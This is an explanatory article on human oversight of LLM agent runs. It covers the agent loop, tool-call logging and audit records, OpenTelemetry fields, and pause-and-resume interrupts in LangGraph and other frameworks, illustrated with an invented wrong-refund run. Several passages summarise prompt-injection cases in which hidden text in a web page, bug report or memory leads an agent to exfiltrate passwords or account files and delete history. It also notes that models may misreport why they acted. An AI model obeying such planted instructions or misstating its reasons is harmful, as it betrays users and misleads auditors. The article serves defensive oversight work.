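# Human oversight of LLM agent runs through breakpoints, stepping, checkpoints and tool-call logs

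## What an agent run is and how people can intervene in it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and software tools carry them out, in a loop, until a task ends. Companies use agents to fix code, research questions on the web and handle customer requests. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the last action. It may take seconds or hours and include hundreds of actions, some of which can't be undone, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file. People therefore want to inspect a run in progress, stop it before a harmful action, change its course, and find out afterwards what happened.

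Programmers have long done something similar with debuggers, which halt ordinary software midway so that someone can inspect it. This is harder with an agent because, as Hutter and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentStepper*, large parts of its behaviour emerge only when the program, the model and the environment interact, rather than being written in its code. A conventional debugger shows how the program contacts a remote model, but very little about why the run took the direction it did.

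### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. It builds the prompts, runs the tools, stores the state and usually writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this in a loop. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request.
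2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response.
3. The response contains either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that gives a tool's name and arguments.
4. If there is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the call and its result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call.

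Most human oversight depends on the gap between steps 3 and 4. A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so the harness can hold, alter or refuse the request. A refusal does not necessarily end the run. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for a kit for building agents on its Claude models, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

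The other place people can intervene is the prompt. Codex sends the entire history with every request, so anyone who can edit that history can change the input to the next response.

Writers on agents use "turn" in two senses, which matters when someone limits the number of turns in a run. Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the final answer as one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation counts each round trip between the model and its tools as a turn. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and tests again in the third, and reports in the fourth. A limit of two turns would stop that run before the edit.

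### A run with one wrong refund

In this invented run, a shop asks an agent to refund duplicate charges on accounts A, B and C and tell the customers. The agent has three tools: `look_up_charges` lists the charges on an account, `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer's card, and `send_email` sends a message. Most lines of the table cover a tool call and its result, but the refund on account B has separate lines for the request and its execution.

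| Step | Event | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness sends the prompt with the task, the account names and the tool definitions | Yes |
| 2 | `look_up_charges` (A) returns two charges of $40 on 3 March, both for order 5001 | Yes |
| 3 | `issue_refund` (A, $40) succeeds | No |
| 4 | `send_email` informs customer A | No |
| 5 | `look_up_charges` (B) returns two charges of $60 on 4 March, for orders 5002 and 5003 | Yes |
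| 6 | The model responds that B's second charge is a duplicate and requests `issue_refund` (B, $60) | Yes |
| 7 | The harness executes the request, and the wrong refund goes out | No |
| 8 | `send_email` informs customer B | No |
| 9 | `look_up_charges` (C) returns two charges of $15 on 6 March, both for order 5004 | Yes |
| 10 | `issue_refund` (C, $15) succeeds | No |
| 11 | `send_email` informs customer C | No |
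| 12 | The model responds that it has refunded one duplicate charge on each account, and the run ends | Yes |

Customers A and C each paid twice for one order. Customer B placed two orders at the same price on the same day and owed both payments. The evidence was available at step 5, two steps before the money was sent. Someone who reads only the closing message at step 12 won't see that anything went wrong.

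In the table, an action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with the means available. The lookups and the model's responses are reversible because they change only the agent's own records, which the harness can truncate. The refunds and emails are irreversible because they reach other people. The shop could charge customer B again, but that would be a new transaction that the customer could dispute, and a second email would not remove the first.

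Irreversible actions like these seem to be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call in isolation, and Anthropic could not separate real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading files and running tests. In the refund run, six of the nine tool calls are irreversible, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular deployment.

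Coding agents can also take irreversible actions. Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

### The state of a run

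Whether people can undo a step depends on where it made changes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the state that an agent reads and writes into four stores. One of these, the environment, covers both local files and remote services, and separating those gives five kinds of state.

- The model's context is the material in the current prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount, so when the context grows too long the harness replaces older parts with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's documentation warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive it.
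- The stored history is the full transcript of the run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. In Anthropic's *Work with sessions* it consists of the prompt, every tool call, every result and every response, and the software writes it to disk automatically.
- Files and processes are on the machine where the agent works.
- Memory kept between runs holds notes that one run writes and a later run loads.
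- The outside world includes bank accounts, inboxes and other organisations' servers.

A harness can restore a folder it has copied, but it has no copy of a customer's inbox to restore. Shah and Kathrotia stress that removing part of a conversation from the prompt undoes neither a file write nor a request that has already been sent. If someone deleted step 7 from the context and the stored history of the refund run, customer B would still have the $60, but the model's next response would be based on a history without the refund, which would probably lead to a second refund.

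Compaction can also limit what people can read. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that carries what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. The model can use this item, but a person reading the prompt cannot tell what it contains.

### Observe, pause, resume and fork

Observing a run means reading its events, live or later, without altering them. This is difficult because runs can produce so much text. Hutter and Pradel cite figures from *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), which examined 120 runs of three agents that repair code. AutoCodeRover averaged 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run over 6 cycles, RepairAgent 220,000 over 34, and OpenHands 1.2 million over 29.

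These totals exceed what a person would have to read, because they count the input prompt again at every cycle. Suppose the first prompt has *p* tokens, each cycle adds *k*, and the harness re-sends everything. Over *n* cycles the model processes *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens, while the final history is only *p* + *nk* tokens long. With *p* = 2,000, *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 30, the model processes 495,000 input tokens, and a person who skips the repetitions reads 32,000.

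The log of a single agent run can take roughly half an hour to read. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) analysed two runs in which a team of agents answered a research question, both times incorrectly. One log held 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the other held 90 messages and 7,230 words. One person could not read several hundred such logs a day.

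It is also hard to predict how much a reviewer will have to read. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. The highest token count for a problem was about twice the lowest on average, and 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in the attempts with high token counts, so a longer log does not necessarily contain more worth reading.

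Pausing a run halts the loop and keeps its state intact. A pause after step 6 saves the $60, but a pause after step 7 can only prevent the email. People can set the harness to stop and ask before an action, or they can watch and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that more experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, lean more towards interrupting. New users let every action through without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (as Bolin uses the word).

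Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, and adds that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and review the output before they release it. With refunds, there is no time for such a review. In the example run, a person would have to read step 5, notice the order numbers and press stop before the harness moved from step 6 to step 7, which may take less than a second. For an irreversible action, it is much safer for the harness to halt automatically.

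Resuming a run means continuing it from the state in which it stopped, with or without new input such as an approval, a refusal or a correction. At step 6, for example, a person could refuse the refund and add that the order numbers differ. The harness would pass this reply to the model as the result of the tool call, and the run could go on to account C.

To fork a run is to continue it from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) as a new branch, usually with something changed, while keeping the original history. Someone could fork the refund run after step 5, add the rule that duplicate charges must share an order number, and compare the new step 6 with the old one. Forking does not undo effects outside the run. If the original run has already carried out step 7, its effect on customer B's bank account is still there when the new branch starts.

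### The developer, the approver and the auditor

Three people may want to use these operations on the same run, and a tool built for one may not meet the needs of another.

The developer is looking for a fault in the agent. In the refund run, a likely cause is that the prompt never defines a duplicate. The developer can test this by changing the prompt and running the agent again several times, because the same prompt can produce different responses. The developer has time to do this and can replace the real tools with harmless imitations. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who were reading through long text files of messages after each run. The developers wanted to interrupt agents, go back to an earlier point and edit the messages.

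The approver must allow or refuse one action, perhaps while doing other work. The request at step 6 gives an account and an amount, as the correct requests for A and C do. To judge it, the approver needs to see the two order numbers from step 5 next to the request. A prompt that shows only the tool's name and arguments omits them, and a developer's complete view of the run includes them among thousands of other words.

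The auditor reviews the run weeks or months later and cannot pause it. The auditor needs to know who allowed the refund, when, and on what information, and whether the record is complete. Logs made for developers often lack this information, though a developer looking for a bad prompt would hardly notice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent runs through an automatic rule-checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

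Some features that are useful to developers damage the evidence auditors need. If a developer edits a tool's output mid-run to test a theory, the transcript shows the model responding to something no tool returned. Rolling a run back also truncates its stored history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep approvals and the audit log in a separate, append-only store that the agent cannot modify.

The approver's tools can also be inadequate for the auditor. The word "approved" is enough for the harness to proceed to step 7, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the order numbers were on the screen when the approver pressed the button.

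## Recording every model call and tool call

An auditor who asks months later why customer B received $60 depends on the records made during the run. Developers therefore have to decide in advance where to capture events and what to store about each one.

### Where to capture events

Developers can record events in the agent's own program, in the framework it runs on, between the harness and the model, or in the operating system.

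A developer adds lines to the agent's program that write to the log before and after each tool call. These lines can record any data available to the program, such as an order number or the name of the employee who approved a refund. However, the log covers only the calls the developer remembered to include.

Many frameworks, which are libraries that supply a ready-made agent loop, have tracing built in. Once a developer turns it on, it records every model call and tool call that passes through the framework, but not work that a tool starts elsewhere. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that even a single shell command can do work that such a log misses. The framework records that the agent executed a script, but not which files the script changed.

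A proxy is a program that forwards requests from the harness to the model and records exactly what the model received and sent back. A reader can compare consecutive prompts to find text that the harness removed during compaction. But a proxy doesn't record direct evidence that a tool ran. In the refund run, it would record the request at step 6 and then, in the next prompt, the harness's statement that the refund had succeeded. If an employee had approved the refund in between, the proxy would probably not record the approval.

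The operating system handles every new process, opened file and network connection, so a recorder at that level captures effects that the agent's program never reports. The purpose of those effects is hard to determine from the recording. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, note that a process number does not show which agent or tool call started the process. A shell command in the agent's log, in turn, does not prove that the command ran.

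| Capture point | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Whatever the developer chooses, including approvals | Calls the developer forgot |
| Framework | Model calls and tool calls made through the framework | Effects of programs that a tool starts |
| Proxy | Exact prompts and responses | Whether a tool ran, and most human decisions |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections on the machine | The purpose of an action, and changes on other machines |

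Most commercial products depend on the agent's program or framework to record calls. Wong and Chen checked the documentation of LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, AgentOps and W&B Weave in September 2026 and found no built-in collection of operating-system events. Customers could still send in such data themselves.

AgentSight records both an agent's exchanges with the model and its effects on the system. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core. Some of these programs attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, where they can read the model's prompts and responses without any change to the agent. Others record processes, files and connections. AgentSight links a response to an effect if the process that caused the effect descends from the agent, if the effect follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if the two share details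 such as a filename.

In one trial, the instructions in a software project led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and covered the whole chain from the web page to the upload. On three ordinary coding tasks, AgentSight added 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% to the running time. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

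Links between commands and processes can be wrong, particularly when several agents work at once. ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process matches, and otherwise leaves the link blank. Wong and Chen argue that blaming the wrong agent can do more harm than admitting that the responsible agent is unknown. Their controlled tests still produced false links when the recorder had missed the real process and exactly one other process matched.

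ExecWeave's portable recorder is prone to such misses because it takes periodic snapshots, and a short-lived process can start and finish between two of them. It also slows the run, with median increases in running time of 62.3% to 408.8% across three test workloads. The percentage would probably be lower in a real agent run, because the test scripts wrote files and launched processes continuously, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

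For refunds, the operating system adds little because it can show only that the harness contacted the payment company. The money moves on the payment company's computers, so that company's records are a better independent check.

### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

Recorders usually arrange events as a trace, a tree of timed steps. Each step is called a span and has a name, a start time, an end time and a pointer to the larger step it belongs to. One span would cover the whole refund run. It would contain ten spans for model calls and nine for tool calls if each response contained at most one tool call.

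Engineers developed traces to follow a request through many servers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that with agents, they need to reconstruct how the agent reached a decision. A trace of the refund run would show that the refund on account B came after the lookup and took one second, but not which data the agent based the refund on.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the fields in a span, so that one company's viewer can read logs from another company's framework. The conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. A reference note in *NovaFabric* (2026), dated a week later, also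 reports no tagged releases.

Field names have changed. For example, the field for the model's provider was `gen_ai.system` and is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing software, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specified that older recording tools should keep their old names unless the user asks for the new ones. Two tools can therefore follow the conventions and still record the same fact under different names, so a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

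These were the main fields shortly before the move:

| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | The type of step, such as `chat` or `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required for model calls | The provider, as far as the recorder can tell |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available | The model that the harness asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | The model that responded |
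| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended | The length of the prompt and the response |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended | The tool, and an identifier for the call |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Off by default | The text of the prompt and the response |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off by default | What the tool received and returned |

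With the default settings, an auditor of the refund run would see in the log when the agent made each of its three `issue_refund` calls, but not the accounts or amounts. Even with every field turned on, a tool call's span has no standard field for an approval or the approver's name.

### A log entry for one refund

Shah and Kathrotia propose a fuller format. They identify eight points at which a harness moves state, and want it to write a record at each. These audit points are:

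- observation, when a tool's result enters the context
- context assembly, when the harness loads rules, tool definitions and memories
- compaction
- memory writes
- consolidation, when the harness merges stored memories
- actions
- rollback
- delegation, when an agent hands work to a sub-agent

All eight use a common record with six groups of fields: the record's position and time, the acting component and its authority, the inputs, the outputs, the checks that ran, and the saved state needed for recovery. Many fields hold a digest, a short code that is computed from some content and changes if that content changes.

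Suppose the shop requires approval for every refund, and an employee approved the one on account B. A full entry for step 7 might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Action; run 118, step 7; digest of the previous entry | Fixes the order and helps to reveal later changes |
| Time | Requested 10:14:07; approved 10:14:16; sent 10:14:17; completed 10:14:18 | Shows that approval came first, and how long it took |
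| Acting component | Harness, at the model's request | Separates the program's actions from the model's and the employee's |
| Responsible party | The shop's refunds team | Identifies whose authority the agent used |
| Tool and arguments | `issue_refund`, account B, $60 | States exactly what the harness sent |
| Result | Success; payment reference 7731 | Allows a comparison with the payment company's records |
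| Approval | Number 52; allowed; executed once | Ties the payment to one decision |
| Approver | Employee 14; copy of the approval screen | Shows who decided, and what they could see |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; prompt version 12 | Shows which configuration produced the request |
| Source of the data | `look_up_charges` result from step 5, orders 5002 and 5003; from the shop's billing system | Lets the auditor check the request against the evidence |
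| Checks | Amount below $100: passed, by fixed rule | Shows which safeguards ran |
| Recovery | Checkpoint after step 6; state on the model's server not visible | Shows what the shop could restore |

This entry adds the approver's identity, a copy of the screen, and the model and prompt versions to the common format. An auditor could use it to see that the order numbers differed, whether the screen showed those numbers, and that the employee took nine seconds.

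The responsible party needs its own field because the account that makes a payment may not belong to anyone involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the credential an agent holds from the authority a person gave it for a task. The shop's payment credential might work for refunds of any size, even if the employee who started the run is only allowed to authorise refunds up to $100.

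Each approval also needs a count of how many times the harness has used it. If an agent repeats an action after an error or resumes after a crash, the harness may execute the action several times on one approval, for example by paying the same refund twice.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented example to show why versions should be recorded. A bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and a customer complains months later. By then the bank may have changed the model, the prompt or the settings several times. Investigators need to know which versions were running when the chatbot made the recommendation and who approved their release, but many organisations scatter this information across configuration files, software logs and emails. The model name in the harness's request may not identify the exact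 version that ran. In OpenTelemetry's example, a harness requests `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`.

The harness itself has to attach the source of the data, because an attacker can write a false source into a web page or document. Shah and Kathrotia cite Kekatos and colleagues (2026), who found that one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it stopped this attack.

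*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, also includes digests of the agent's program and tools. These would show whether someone had changed the code behind `issue_refund` between two runs.

### What ordinary logs leave out

An incomplete log can make an attack look like normal work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud passwords, sends them to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The log lists a series of tool calls that the developer had permitted, with nothing to connect them to the bug report.

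Leaving approvals and timestamps out of the log also causes false alarms. A rule such as "no refund before approval" can't be checked reliably without both. When they were missing, the rule-checker that Kekatos and colleagues tested caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Compaction can remove the user's instructions without any sign in the log. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the compaction methods it tested kept only 17% of user constraints on average. Suppose the shop had told the agent at the start to refund only charges with the same order number. After compaction, that rule might be missing from the prompt but still appear near the start of the transcript, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had disobeyed it.

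To prevent this confusion, Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness list the user's constraints before each compaction and then record which ones remain in the summary. A program can compare exact items such as order numbers. If the summary rephrases a rule, a second model has to judge whether the meaning is intact, and that judgement can be wrong.

Memory writes create a similar gap between runs. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and followed them later on other websites. The log of the later run would show only that the agent loaded a memory. To trace the memory, an auditor needs a record of who wrote it, in which run, and from what source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents, adds that logs should record when a memory stops being valid.

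Work handed to sub-agents is often hard to follow because each agent keeps its own log. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), for example, following a request through the five agents requires joining their separate logs. Passing a shared trace identifier from agent to agent would make this easier, but it would not necessarily show who had authorised what. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research in which different assignments of authority produced identical logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore stores the identity of the requesting agent, a link to the request in that agent's log, and the limits of the authority it passed on.

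Finally, a log may lack the model's reasoning, the text in which some models work through a problem before they respond. Providers may withhold this text or return only a summary, and *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that providers' contracts may prohibit customers from logging it.

### A test of different logs on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested whether their records make faults easier to find. They wrote harness software that covers all eight audit points, and used it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were harmless, and included approved actions, compactions and rollbacks that worked properly. The other 120 contained faults from six families, with 20 runs each:

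- tool output with hidden instructions and a false source
- compaction that dropped a user's constraint
- consolidation that removed the limits on how an agent could use a memory
- an old approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old state on the model's server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Fault traced to the correct step |
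|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Audit points, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Audit points, full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The span log raised false alarms because it had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked like violations. The tool-call log missed contaminated memories, reused approvals and leftover server state. Fixed rules at the audit points missed only the cases where compaction had rephrased a constraint and lost its meaning.

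Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields from the full records to see which ones mattered. The links from outputs back to inputs mattered most for tracing these faults. Without them, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and server-state fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons before and after a rewrite.

The comparison favours the new format because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, built the harness and designed the records to reveal faults of this kind. A log without compaction records is unlikely to reveal that compaction dropped a constraint. The results show that ordinary logs lack the information needed to find these faults, but they don't measure how often such faults occur in practice or what share of real faults the audit points would catch. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests with live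 models in production.

The test produced no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but if those runs were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 2.5%, or 250 false alarms per 10,000 harmless runs. A program did the tracing in this test, and it is still unknown whether people find faults faster with these records.

### A model's stated reason

At step 6 of the refund run, the model wrote that customer B's second charge was a duplicate. A log with this message is good evidence that the model wrote it before the refund, but much weaker evidence of why the model requested the refund.

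The model may have compared the two charges, noticed the same amount and date, and ignored the order numbers. Or it may have assumed from the task that accounts A, B and C each had a duplicate, without really comparing the charges. It could have written the same sentence in either case. The model generates both its explanation and its tool call as text, and an ordinary harness does not check that one led to the other.

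Recent designs for agent logs take account of this. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Wong and Chen store the agent's reports separately from what the operating system observed, and grade any inferred link between the two as weak evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* records only the proposed action and what followed. It omits reasoning, partly because the form of reasoning differs between models and versions.

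Leaving all reasoning out of the log seems excessive where a provider lets customers keep it. A stated reason can contain claims that an auditor can check, even if it does not describe the real cause. If the model had written that both charges belonged to order 5002, the lookup at step 5 would prove it wrong, and the developer would know where to start looking for the fault.

Asking another model to explain the run does not remove the difficulty. AgentSight sends its combined trace to a second language model, which describes suspicious behaviour and gives a confidence score. In the trial with the hidden prompt, the second model correctly concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. It reached that conclusion by comparing the task with the actions, which did not require knowing why the first model chose them.

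The source field in the log entry has a similar limit, because the harness can record that the result of step 5 was in the prompt but cannot observe whether the model used it. Repeated runs with a changed prompt give better evidence of what influenced the model. If the model mostly stopped requesting the refund on account B once the prompt stated that some accounts may have no duplicate charges, the assumption in the original task would be a likely cause of the request.

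### Storage and personal data

The records are small, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test. Seven of the eight record types took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to write, and compaction records took 81.6 microseconds. At about 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand records would need half a megabyte of storage, and a million such runs a day would need half a terabyte.

These figures exclude most of the text, which the records only point to. A log that stores the whole prompt at every model call repeats most of the messages. At roughly four bytes per token, the prompts of the earlier 30-cycle run would take up 2 megabytes, compared with 0.13 megabytes for its final history. A harness can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and recording which messages each prompt contained.

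Images need much more space. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need screenshots in their logs, since nobody can retrieve the same screen later. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. Storing only the relevant part of each screen would reduce the size.

Complete logs also collect personal data. The refund run would leave copies of customers' purchases, email addresses and messages in a system that developers may be able to search freely. Logs of coding agents can contain passwords and private source code. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and responses out by default, citing storage costs, privacy rules and the need for separate access controls. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. The shop's developers could then study timings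 and errors without seeing customers' emails, while an auditor with permission could also open the emails.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest a similar division, with identifiers replaced by keyed hashes. An ordinary digest of an account number offers little protection, because someone could compute the digest of every possible account number and look for a match. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, and an auditor with the key can still find every entry about customer B.

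Hiding or deleting too much can defeat the purpose of the log. If the shop removed order numbers as personal data, an auditor could no longer tell that the refund on account B was a mistake. The shop could safely remove the customer's name and most of the email. When an agent saves a note to memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the part of the transcript behind it for as long as the note exists. If the agent used a note from the refund run for years, this may conflict with a promise to delete customer data after a few months.

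## Pausing a run and resuming it

A log can show that the refund on account B was wrong, but only after the money has gone. To prevent the refund, the harness has to pause between steps 6 and 7, keep the run's state while a person decides, and then continue without losing or repeating any work.

### Breakpoints and interrupts

A breakpoint is a place, set before the run starts, where the run always halts. An interrupt is a halt that the agent's program triggers during the run, usually when some condition is met. The run then waits for outside input.

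LangGraph, a library for building agents, offers both breakpoints and interrupts. A developer writes the agent as a graph whose nodes are functions, for example one node that calls the model and another that executes tool calls. To set a breakpoint, the developer names a node, and the run halts before or after it every time. To set an interrupt, the developer calls `interrupt()` inside a node, at any line and under any condition.

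Breakpoints are easy to set and hard to bypass, because they halt the run whatever the tool call contains, but they halt it far too often. In the refund run, a breakpoint before the node that executes tool calls would halt the run nine times, three of them for lookups that change nothing. The command that continues from a breakpoint can't pass on a person's decision, so someone who wanted to refuse the refund would have to edit the saved state. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, recommends breakpoints for debugging and advises against them for human approval.

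An interrupt can show a person a question and pass the answer back to the run. It can also be limited to certain actions, such as refunds above $50, which would halt the run once rather than the three times needed to check every refund. But someone has to choose the condition in advance. The $50 limit catches the wrong refund only because customer B's orders happened to be expensive. If they had cost $30 each, the refund would have gone through.

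In some frameworks, the same setting can pause a run at every call to a tool or only at certain calls. The OpenAI Agents SDK lets a developer mark a tool as always needing approval, which works like a breakpoint, or supply a function that decides whether each call needs it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* gives the example of an email tool that needs approval only if the subject line contains "spam".

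### LangGraph's interrupt, step by step

An interrupt in LangGraph needs a checkpointer, which saves the run's state, and a thread ID, which identifies the saved state to load.

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a payload, such as the proposed refund and the two charges behind it. The function raises an exception, which halts the node.
2. The checkpointer saves the state under the thread ID.
3. LangGraph passes the payload to the program that started the run, which can show it to a person.
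4. The run waits, with no time limit.
5. Once the person has answered, the program invokes the graph again with the same thread ID and a resume command that contains the answer.
6. The node starts again from its first line. When it reaches `interrupt()`, the function returns the answer instead of halting, and the node continues.

Step 6 is easy to overlook. LangGraph goes back to the start of the node, not to the line where it halted, because an exception discards a function's local variables and its place in the code. LangChain's *Add human-in-the-loop*, an older guide, shows this with a node that adds one to a counter and then interrupts, so that the counter is at two after one pause and resume.

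The same thing can happen with money. Suppose the model looks up accounts A and B first and then requests both refunds in one response. The shop wants approval only for refunds above $50, so its developer writes this node:

```python
def run_refunds(state):
    for r in state["refunds"]:        # A: $40, then B: $60
        if r["amount"] > 50:
            answer = interrupt({"refund": r, "charges": state["charges"]})
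            if answer != "approve":
                continue
        issue_refund(r["account"], r["amount"])
```

On the first pass, the node refunds $40 to customer A, then halts until an employee decides on the refund for customer B. When the employee answers, the node starts again from the top and refunds customer A another $40 before it returns to the point where it halted. Customer A ends up with $80 even if the employee refuses B's refund.

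The solution is to put the question and the payment in separate nodes, and to have the graph go through both nodes once for each refund:

```python
def review_refund(state):
    r = state["refund"]
    answer = "approve"
    if r["amount"] > 50:
        answer = interrupt({"refund": r, "charges": state["charges"]})
    return {"answer": answer}

def pay_refund(state):
    r = state["refund"]
    if state["answer"] == "approve":
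        issue_refund(r["account"], r["amount"])
```

Now only `review_refund` runs twice, and it changes nothing outside the run. A refund could still go out twice if `pay_refund` crashed after paying and the harness retried it. Idempotency keys are meant to prevent this.

A node also should not call the model before an interrupt. On the rerun, the node would call the model again, which might produce a different refund request. The employee's "approve" would then apply to a request that nobody had seen.

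LangGraph's design causes a few other surprises:

- A general error handler around `interrupt()` catches the exception, so the run doesn't pause. If the code then goes on to the payment, the refund goes out without approval.
- If a node contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to them by position. If the rerun skips the first question, the first answer goes to the second question.
- If a node starts another graph as a function and that inner graph interrupts, the outer node also starts again from its first line.
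- A loop that keeps asking until the answer is valid repeats all its earlier rounds at every resume. The older guide recommended such loops, and LangChain now warns against them.

### Pause functions in four frameworks

The table compares LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and Inspect, which is software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing models and agents.

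| Framework | Where a run can pause | What the reviewer can change | Does the pause survive a restart? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | At any line of a node, or before or after a node | Whatever the developer's code accepts, including the tool call and the state | Yes, if the checkpointer writes to lasting storage | The run waits indefinitely |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | At tool calls that need approval, including those of sub-agents | Approve or reject, with a message to the model | Yes, if the application stores the run's state | The run stays paused until the application resumes it |
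| Claude Agent SDK | At tool calls that no earlier rule has settled, and when the model asks the user a question | Approve, edit the arguments, or reject with a message | Yes, if the developer defers the call instead of waiting for the answer | The run waits indefinitely |
| Inspect | At tool calls that a policy sends to a person, when the agent asks a question, and when an operator steps in | Approve, reject or end the run; custom approvers can also edit the arguments | The pending request does not, but a retry can start from the last checkpoint | The run stays parked |

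Editing a call is useful when the call is nearly right. If the agent tried to refund $60 to a customer who was owed $40, a reviewer in the Claude Agent SDK could correct the amount. In the OpenAI flow, the reviewer would have to reject the call, explain why, and wait for the model to make a new one. An edited call needs two entries in the log, because the action no longer matches the model's original call. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, Inspect keeps both the original call and the modified one.

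A pause can stop only the calls that reach it. In the Claude Agent SDK, a rule that allows `issue_refund` takes effect before the function that would ask a person for approval, so the call runs without anyone seeing it. Anthropic tells developers who want to check such calls to use a separate hook, which runs even when a rule has allowed the call. Inspect is stricter and rejects any call that its policy doesn't mention.

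Some tool calls never pass through the harness, so Inspect cannot hold them. With certain remote tools, the model's provider executes the call while the model is still generating its response. If an approval policy is active, Inspect reports an error instead of letting the run proceed with such tools. Inspect's policies also miss some calls made by scripts. In one mode of Codex, the model's only visible request is to run a script, and no policy reviews the tool calls the script then makes. An approver would have to read the script to find them.

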